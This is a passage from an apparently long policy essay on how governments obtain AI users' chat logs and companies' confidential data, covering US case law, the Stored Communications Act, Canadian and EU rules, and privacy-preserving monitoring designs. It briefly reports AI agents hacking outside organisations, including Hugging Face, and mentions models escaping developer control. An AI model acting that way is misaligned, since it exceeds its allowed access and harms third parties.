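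A state might try to avoid these steps by letting inspectors read the logs whenever they like. Los Angeles did this with hotels, which had to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they were punished. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the register.

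An AI company could likewise use *Patel* to insist on a review before it has to open its logs. But the case protects the hotel rather than its guests, and a company that doesn't mind showing its logs has no reason to invoke it. The Court also allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales. It refused to treat hotels as one of these industries, but the government would have a better argument for including AI companies if Congress began to license AI models.

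### Which earlier record does a log resemble?

If the engineer asks a court to exclude her prompts from evidence, her constitutional protection depends largely on which older type of record the judge compares them to. *Miller* and a 1979 case about dialled phone numbers established the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. A user's name, payment card and login times are close to the records in those cases.

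In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records. The police had obtained records of at least a week of a robbery suspect's movements without a warrant. The Court found that such records reveal far more than cheques do, and that people can't avoid creating them without giving up their phones.

The most recent guidance comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres at about the time of the crime. The data came from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position every two minutes. The government argued that users had chosen to turn Location History on and that two hours of data revealed little. The Court rejected both arguments by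 six votes to three. It compared the data to a personal journal and said that they remain the user's own even on Google's servers, as emails and photographs do.

A chat log is more like a journal than a list of locations is. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), practising lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that the reasoning of *Chatrie* extends to prompts but that the ruling itself covers only location. They would combine *Chatrie* with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a provider.

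A prosecutor could answer that an email provider only carries messages between other people, whereas an AI company is the recipient of what its users write. Search engines are also recipients, and state courts disagree about whether searches are private. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, reports that Pennsylvania's supreme court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

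After *Chatrie*, email and journals are the better comparison for most prompts. People use chatbots to draft letters and think through problems, and they don't expect the company's staff to read what they write. An agent's log is harder to classify. Speakers at a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where several agents or outside plug-ins handle the data. The engineer faces a further difficulty because the account belongs to her employer, which could choose to give the log to the police.

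In May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. Most cases involving chat histories probably won't produce one, because investigators who already have a warrant don't need to argue that a warrant was unnecessary.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover AI companies?

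The Stored Communications Act could protect prompts even if the Constitution does not. The legal site Lawfare explains that the act limits what companies may disclose voluntarily and sets the rules by which the state can compel disclosure. But Congress wrote it for the services of 1986. It covers companies that either let people send and receive electronic communications or store or process data for the public.

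*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that AI companies fit one or both definitions. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer answers. On that reasoning, prompts and replies are the content of an electronic communication. The journal *Colorado Lawyer* cites a similar case in which a court applied the Act to private messages on Facebook and MySpace.

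*Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, takes the opposite view of consumer chatbots and cites the order that made OpenAI produce millions of chats in the copyright litigation. That order is weak evidence about police powers, because OpenAI was itself being sued and the chats were anonymised. A better argument for that view comes from the Act itself. For storage and processing services, the Act protects content only if the company may not access it for any purpose other than providing those services. A company that trains new models on its customers' chats arguably has another purpose.

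If courts accept this argument, business customers whose contracts forbid training will have more protection than people who use a free chatbot. The pharmacist has more at stake than an American user, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the 1986 Act does protect foreigners' emails on US servers, so the Act may be her only protection in an American court.

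Companies have partly settled the question through their own policies, which they can change much more easily than Congress can change a law. The Act's text requires a warrant only for content up to 180 days old, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)*, but OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for all content that US authorities request. OpenAI's Irish company, which contracts with European users, requires an order approved by an Irish judge and generally sends other countries' police through diplomatic channels. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

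### The demands so far

Government requests to AI companies are still few, but they are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025, and 794 in the first half of 2026. Of the most recent requests, 146 were for content and 28 were emergency requests.

Companies don't grant every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for other data, but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received 22 requests for data in the same period and provided some data in nine cases. It also received seven requests to preserve data while the authorities sought legal process. It had received none in the previous six months.

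These figures leave out chats that the police find on a suspect's own phone. In one vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers the passcode, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

AI companies send far more reports on their own initiative than they receive requests from governments. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. The law requires companies to report such material only when they know of it, so they don't have to search for it.

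The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in October 2025, also came from a child abuse investigation. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of the exchanges. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agent didn't know the man's name, so the warrant identified his account by the prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data.

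Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited, because it was very unlikely that anyone else had received the same long answers. But the warrant also shows that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt, so the police could ask for everyone who sent a certain prompt, which Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant". A request for everyone who asked how a nerve agent works might identify a poisoner, but it would also include pharmacists, novelists and students.

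Google's experience suggests how fast such demands could grow. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. *Chatrie* left open whether geofence warrants are valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the later steps of the warrant in that case invalid, because the police chose whose data to examine more closely and whose names to obtain without going to a judge.

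OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account or accounts "unambiguously", which gives the company a reason to refuse a broad reverse warrant. A prosecutor could reply that a prompt unambiguously identifies the accounts that submitted it, even if there are a great many. Courts should require more than a shared topic before approving such a warrant. The Holmes prompt was an acceptable basis for a request because investigators already had evidence against the person who wrote it.

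### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Even with a valid warrant, prosecutors generally can't use confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, which are protected by attorney-client privilege. In early 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan had to decide whether this privilege covered documents that a fraud defendant named Heppner had made with Claude. Heppner had prepared the documents to discuss with his lawyers and later shared them. His lawyers conceded that he had prepared them on his own initiative, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

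Rakoff ruled for the government, finding that attorney-client privilege did not protect the exchanges because Claude is not a lawyer and they were not confidential. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which told users that the company might disclose their data to third parties even without a subpoena. He also ruled that the exchanges were not protected by the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

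In June, a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, reached a different result in a civil case. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that she quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product. The same month, another federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, but let him claim privilege over particular items later. Suarez and Mieczkowski advise lawyers to warn clients about this risk before they face charges.

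Rakoff's result would probably survive *Chatrie*, since the privilege protects conversations with lawyers and Heppner's were with Claude. His argument that the privacy policy ended confidentiality is weaker now. Nearly every online service reserves the right to share some data, and if that were enough to end confidentiality, emails to a lawyer wouldn't be confidential either.

A new privilege for AI chats, like the one for psychotherapy, would protect people who confide in a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer or a therapist. But therapists have duties in return. In 1976, California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens to harm. AI companies now face demands for a similar duty, even though their users' chats have no such privilege.

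### Telling the police about dangerous users

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24 (2026). On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It said that its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning (1News, 2026).

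More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack. A threshold that requires an imminent threat will miss even a credible plan at that stage. The ban also had limited effect, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has since changed its safety procedures, and *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes a company executive as saying that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today.

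In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. Chatbot companies would need crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). They would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* indicates that companies would not have to search for harmful content and notes that the bill leaves key details to later regulations. So it is not yet clear when a company would have to call the police.

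British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, she also asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). As of 2 December, a parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill (Michael Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026)).

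Critics fear that companies will report too much. A commentary in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will make them overcautious. If companies had to report every user they ban, the police could not find the few dangerous ones among them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, for all kinds of violations (Anthropic, 2026). About one in ten of the appeals it received succeeded.

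American law creates two further obstacles. If the Stored Communications Act covers AI companies, it generally forbids them from voluntarily giving the police a user's prompts. Its emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious injury that calls for disclosure without delay, which is close to the threshold that failed in Tumbler Ridge. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new policy lets the company share consumers' conversations with the police on a "good faith belief" and without a court order. A privacy policy might count as the user's consent, but few users will have read it.

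The other obstacle arises if Congress orders companies to look for dangerous users. A company that searches its own records for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment, which binds only the government. If a statute requires the search, a defendant can argue that the company acted for the state and needed a warrant. This is one reason a duty to report what staff have already found is safer than a duty to search.

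A reasonable duty would start with the kind of review that OpenAI's staff carried out in June 2025, but drop the requirement that the threat be imminent. Staff would report a user who had described a serious attack on an identifiable person or place and had shown some sign of meaning it, such as trying to get a weapon. They would send only the relevant passages to a trained police unit. This would still expose some people who were writing fiction or venting anger. The duty might not have prevented the attack in Tumbler Ridge, since nobody can know what the police would have done with a report.

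### Objections and replies

EFF, the digital rights group, warns that without privacy protection people will avoid using chatbots to learn, express themselves and seek help. Some evidence for this chilling effect comes from other services. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and most readers were presumably curious or studying.

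Fear of surveillance can stop people from asking a model questions even when the actual risk is tiny, because people act on what they believe about surveillance and few of them read transparency reports. OpenAI received 146 requests for content in six months and has more than 800 million weekly users, but these figures don't measure the questions users decide not to ask. Outside emergencies, US police also need a warrant or its equivalent to get content from OpenAI. The low risk is the best reply to concerns about this chilling effect, but it applies only to targeted warrants that the public can understand, because reverse warrants and blanket logs do reach ordinary users. American courts rarely accept a chilling effect alone as grounds for a lawsuit, so legislators will have to take it into account themselves.

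Warrants also do not stop thieves from stealing the records that a company has to keep. Security officials can point out that the same logs help companies notice stolen accounts, and that most companies store prompts anyway. This is a good answer for a company that already keeps logs for 30 days, but it does not justify forcing a hospital with a zero data retention contract to let its provider start storing patients' details.

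Treating users differently by nationality is unfair to people like the engineer, who lives and works under the same rules as her American colleague. It also intrudes on citizens, who have to prove their citizenship. People who defend such treatment on security grounds reply that foreign governments can put pressure on their own nationals, and that a state has special duties to its own citizens. The first point gives some support to rules aimed at countries that do this, but none to a blanket rule that treats a Canadian the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The second might justify giving Americans access first, but not reading foreigners' prompts with less cause, because a French pharmacist's questions are as private as an American pharmacist's.

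Secret demands make all of these problems harder to detect. National security letters usually come with a ban on telling the user, and judges can impose similar bans with other demands. Companies are allowed to report the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to about four-fifths of the 309 ordinary requests it received in those months. Anthropic's latest range, for 2024, was 0 to 99.

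Investigators need some secrecy because a suspect who learns of a warrant can destroy evidence or warn accomplices. That danger usually passes when the police make an arrest or close the case. OpenAI promises to notify users once a ban on disclosure expires, but a ban without an end date may never expire. Congress could require judges to set an end date for every ban and to hear new reasons before extending it.

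## Which business secrets would the demands expose?

If the police obtain the log of the engineer's agent, they get her prompt, her employer's source code, a description of three flaws in a water pump, and a step-by-step record of how the AI company's agent works. Some of this may be a trade secret, which the law treats as a kind of property.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) lists three conditions for information to be a trade secret under EU law: it must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. American law uses nearly the same test. A company still owns a trade secret after giving it to an official who must keep it confidential, but the secret loses its value once it is public.

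### Three owners

An AI company wants to protect its customer list, its usage figures, the scores at which its classifiers block a request, and the details of its models. Suppose a government record shows that one bank accounts for 8% of a company's sales and halved its use in September. A rival who saw that record would know which bank to call and that it might be ready to switch.

Customers' secrets include source code, planned mergers, patient files and legal advice. For example, the engineer's agent wrote a report on three flaws in the pump and how it tested them. If the report leaked before towns had installed the repair, an attacker could use it to break into their pumps. Disclosing metadata can also harm customers. If a law firm and an investment bank both start using a model heavily late at night during the same two weeks, a trader might guess that a merger is coming.

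Intermediaries have clients they would rather not reveal to the AI company. If an identity rule made the Dublin app maker send the name of each hospital with its requests, the AI company would have a list of potential customers for any medical product of its own. Secrecy laws that bind officials wouldn't protect the app maker, because the names would go directly to the AI company. The app maker would need a contract that forbids the AI company to use the names for sales.

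The three owners don't always have the same interests. When a government sends a demand to the AI company, that company decides what to mark as secret, and it will probably protect its own classifier thresholds more carefully than someone else's pump design.

### What American law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets they learn at work. The act, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, covers much more than trade secrets, including a firm's operations and the "amount or source of any income". It would almost certainly cover a list of customers and what they paid. An official who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in jail, and the loss of their job.

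The Act covers only disclosures that no law authorises, so it does little to stop agencies from sharing secrets with each other, because they can often find a law that lets them. It restricts disclosure but not use, so an official who acts on information in a company's customer list may not violate it. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must also prove that the official knew the disclosure was forbidden, so an official who carelessly lets hackers in probably hasn't committed a crime under the Act. Companies can't sue under the Act, but since a 1979 Supreme Court decision they have been able to ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their secrets.

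Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold confidential commercial information. The leading case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture about stores that accept food stamps. Casebriefs' *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* explains that the department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld each store's annual food-stamp sales.

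Lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold business information only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

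An AI company's usage volumes closely resemble the stores' sales. Customer names are less clearly confidential, because a company that displays a bank's logo on its website can't claim that the bank's name is secret. A company that has to hand over a customer list should first ask for a written promise of confidentiality.

An agency may also stop defending Exemption 4 in court. The Department of Agriculture lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case. An AI company's customers might never get that chance. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a business before releasing confidential information it submitted, but that business would be the AI company, not its customers.

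In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for destroying their value. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and a new law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether Monsanto was entitled to compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a "taking" that required payment. After 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose their data, so those that applied anyway had accepted the risk.

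Congress could therefore avoid most claims by warning AI companies in advance. But this has limits. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies hand over ingredient lists the state could publish. A company that wins under *Monsanto* usually gets money, which doesn't make the information secret again.

### What Article 78 adds

The EU's AI Act, as written, protects secrets more thoroughly than the US Trade Secrets Act, which contains no duty to limit data collection or delete data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, everyone involved in applying the AI Act must respect the confidentiality of information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must protect the data against attack and delete it once they no longer need it.

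Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide whatever information criminal law requires. The Commission may also share secrets with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep them confidential. Exceptions for whistleblowers and journalists protect the public when a company uses secrecy to cover up wrongdoing.

None of these laws prevents hackers from stealing documents that agencies are supposed to keep confidential. In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and later published documents about the Covid vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. In 2016 others broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and traded on unpublished company results.

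### Reports, auditors and the NSA

Lawmakers have tried several ways to get information from AI companies without making all of it public. Of these, only California's law and the Commission's powers are in force.

| Regime | What the company provides | Who sees more than the public | Does it reach user-level records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public safety reports, confidential incident reports | State emergency office | Only if an incident report mentions a user |
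| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public reports, unredacted copies, access for auditors | Auditors, Commerce and Justice Departments | Not routinely, but auditors could request them |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Model weights and the software to run them | NSA | No |
| European Commission's powers | Documents, answers, access to the model | Commission and its experts | Possibly, if strictly necessary |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). It requires the largest AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting the government check their claims. The law relies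 more on trust when it comes to redactions, because companies don't have to send the original to the state.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a company that redacts a report to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI security. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor, who could see any records and systems reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor would report at least every six months.

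To check whether a classifier works, an auditor may need to read some of the prompts it flagged, such as the pharmacist's. The drafters seem to have expected this, because they let companies remove personal information from the public version of these assessments. But the auditor would have to keep the supporting material for at least five years, so a prompt that the AI company would have deleted after 30 days could stay in the auditor's files until 2032.

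The bill would also let a company redact its own trade secrets from its safety reports, but not expressly those of its customers. The engineer's employer would have to rely on publication of its flaws counting as a danger to public safety or breaking some other law. The bill exempts the licensed auditors' assessments from freedom-of-information requests, but the section on incident reports has no such exemption, so those reports would depend on Exemption 4 for protection.

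Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It would not cover user records. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model was on sale. The NSA could advise on security threats but not block the release. The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

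This bill demands the AI company's most valuable secret, the model's weights. A thief who took them would have the model itself, which is worse for the company than losing a customer list that shows who uses it. The NSA has lost dangerous software before. From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's hacking tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If the NSA tested models on the company's own computers, it would not hold a copy that could be stolen.

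### Sharing reports between states

A company may have to report the same incident to several states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and reports will go to the state's financial regulator, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company that follows a federal standard instead must still send New York copies of its incident reports, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes.

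*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give the reports to states that have no AI law and could not otherwise get them. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting every state attorney general sign up for incident reports.

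Each additional office that receives a report could leak it. If every office has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independent of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 offices leaks. The federal Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind state officials, and the FRONTIER Act exempts assessments only from the federal information law, so a newspaper might get a document from whichever state has the weakest protection for business secrets. Most states need to know that a model escaped its developer's control and how, but not the name of the customer who was using it.

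### The Commission's powers and its inquiries

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information necessary to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can access.

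The regulation doesn't mention users' prompts, but the machines that host a model may also store them. The limits in Article 78 and data protection law should keep the Commission from browsing prompts. An investigation into whether a company's monitoring missed an attack might still give the Commission a good reason to ask for a few.

The Commission may also require a company to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as a confidential test requires. This stops the company from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them. But if the company's source code later appeared online, the company would have no record of which files the inspectors had opened. An independent body could keep that log instead.

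The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By early September it had sent its first requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's model had attacked three organisations.

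Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A company can answer a question about monitoring by describing its classifiers and staff, without disclosing any user prompts. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. To answer, a company may have to name victims, who might not want their customers to know about the breach.

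The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

In formal proceedings, a company has the right to see the evidence against it, and that evidence may contain other companies' secrets. If the Commission used an Anthropic document in a case against OpenAI, it could let OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted version, but not OpenAI's staff. If the Commission wanted to disclose more, Anthropic would have one week to object. The technology trade association CCIA Europe called the safeguards in the draft rules "disproportionately weak" in its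 *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) and asked for a longer period to object.

A week is little time for a company to check hundreds of documents, especially if it must first ask its customers. But if the company objects, the Commission has to explain its decision and then wait at least another week, during which the company could ask the EU's courts to intervene. Even if a company's documents are confidential, the Commission can use them to prove that the company broke the law.

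### Do companies use secrecy to avoid scrutiny?

Some demands clearly do expose business secrets. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, cited trade secrecy and would not properly explain the result. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

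AI companies have similar incentives. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can hinder oversight under the AI Act by claiming that even basic functions of a system are proprietary. Margoni and King object that the Commission's form for summarising training data leaves too many choices to the companies that fill it in. Constantin also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. The companies may have been evasive, or they may just have misjudged what the office wanted.

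There is also evidence against the claim. Both companies disclosed their agents' attacks themselves, which a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would not do. The distillation campaigns against Claude also showed that competitors do want these companies' secrets.

An outsider can't tell whether a redaction protects a classifier or hides an embarrassing test result. It therefore makes sense to let companies claim secrecy but have someone else judge the claim. Under Margoni and King's proposal, the company would have to prove its need for secrecy, an authority would decide and record its reasons, and a court could review them. The Commission's rules come close to this, since a company that doesn't substantiate its claim can lose protection.

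American law, by contrast, has made it easier to keep business information secret. Under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would likely cause it competitive harm. The consumer group Public Citizen had defended the old test as "sensible and workable" (Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*). A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but courts disagree about how much this requirement adds.

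### Can a government be trusted with the customer list?

An authority can judge a company's claim that information is secret only by reading that information. This is a problem if the same government buys the company's products or is fighting it in court.

The US government has done both with Anthropic, which sued over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. A full customer list would have shown the Pentagon which of its contractors used Claude, and officials could have pressed them to stop using it. Nobody has reported that officials misused the partner lists they received in 2026, but it is unclear whether the Trade Secrets Act would have prevented such misuse. The FRONTIER Act would let the attorney general read a company's unredacted assessment and then sue the company over its contents.

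Governments have long held the secrets of companies they buy from and sue. The US drug regulator knows how manufacturers make medicines that other agencies buy. Defence contractors tell the Pentagon their costs, and the tax agency reads the returns of companies it takes to court. Companies complain about some of this, but they keep doing business with the government.

The history of tax records shows that a legal barrier can work for decades and still fail when an administration badly wants the data. After President Nixon's staff tried to use tax records against political enemies, Congress passed a law in 1976 that bars the tax agency from sharing returns except for listed purposes. In 2025 the agency gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people, and a federal judge found that it had probably broken the law.

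Barring every government with a conflict of interest from holding a customer list would go too far, because almost every large government buys AI models. The danger depends on who can open the list and what they may do with it. A statute could name the officials who may open it, bar them from purchasing decisions and lawsuits involving the company, and require a log of every search that a court can inspect. The United States has published no such rules for the lists it collected in 2026, so AI companies have good reason to give it as few names as they can.

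## Can a state get its answers without seeing customers' data?

To keep certain people from using a model, a state needs a reliable yes or no on whether each user is allowed. It can get this from a list of names, but cryptographers and AI companies have also designed systems in which a customer, a court or a sealed computer holds the data and officials receive only the answer. Officials then have to trust the holder of the data, and some of these systems have not been built.

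### Logs in the customer's own storage

Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for customers that could not accept its 30-day storage rule. Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.2 to review its own software. The bank sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, under its own encryption key and access rules, and its prompts and the model's answers go there. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.

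Anthropic then uses automated systems to scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen the bank's credentials. The bank holds the key but has to let the software use it, because software can't recognise an attack in encrypted text. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security staff collect the case, look up the exchanges in their own storage and decide what to do. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

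EFS was still new in December 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta. Only eligible organisations could use it, and Microsoft's Foundry platform did not support it yet. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers who choose EFS give up some functions, such as sending requests in large batches and running agents on Anthropic's hosted service. Customers turn on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a client who hears that a bank "uses EFS" would need to ask which of these it has turned on.

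Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to its documentation, the two-year exception for flagged prompts and answers also applies under these agreements. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account, in which no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the content. A bank should specify in its contract whether Anthropic can keep and review flagged content.

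For a state, EFS works best when the customer is the victim. If thieves use a bank's API key to attack the bank, the bank gets the warning, holds the evidence and wants to stop them. But if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company that had obtained EFS, the warning would tell the suspect that the software had detected its hacking. Because the company controls the storage, it could try to delete the log before the police arrived. Investigators could not secretly get the prompts from Anthropic, because Anthropic would not have them.

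Anthropic reduces this danger by choosing who may use EFS. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Firms like these rarely run hacking operations. A state could reduce the danger further by requiring customers to give an outside auditor a daily hash of their stored logs. A customer could still delete a log, but investigators would know that it had existed.

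Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start rolling out in September, the customer instead gets the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A state could demand these labels from OpenAI without notifying the customer. But the labels don't include the evidence behind them, and most classifier alarms are false. An official who reads "cyberattack, high" next to the name of the engineer's employer can't tell that she was repairing a pump. Such a label might help justify a warrant for the customer's own log, but only alongside other evidence.

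### Proving a fact without giving a name

Suppose a law bars people of certain nationalities, and certain named individuals, from using a model. With an anonymous credential, the pharmacist in Lyon could prove that she is not on the restricted list without telling the AI company who she is. David Chaum proposed the idea in 1985, and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical version in 2001. It could work like this:

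1. The pharmacist's phone picks a large secret number, which never leaves the phone.
2. She shows her passport to an issuer, such as a French government office. The issuer checks the passport and compares her name with the list of barred individuals.
3. The issuer signs a credential containing her nationality, the result of the name check, a serial number and an expiry date. The signature also covers her secret number, which the phone submits in a sealed form that the issuer can't read.
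4. When she opens an account, the AI company sends her phone a random challenge. It asks for proof that she holds a current credential from an approved issuer, that she passed the name check, and that her nationality is not on the list.
5. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the company that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
6. The company checks the proof with the issuer's public key and opens the account.

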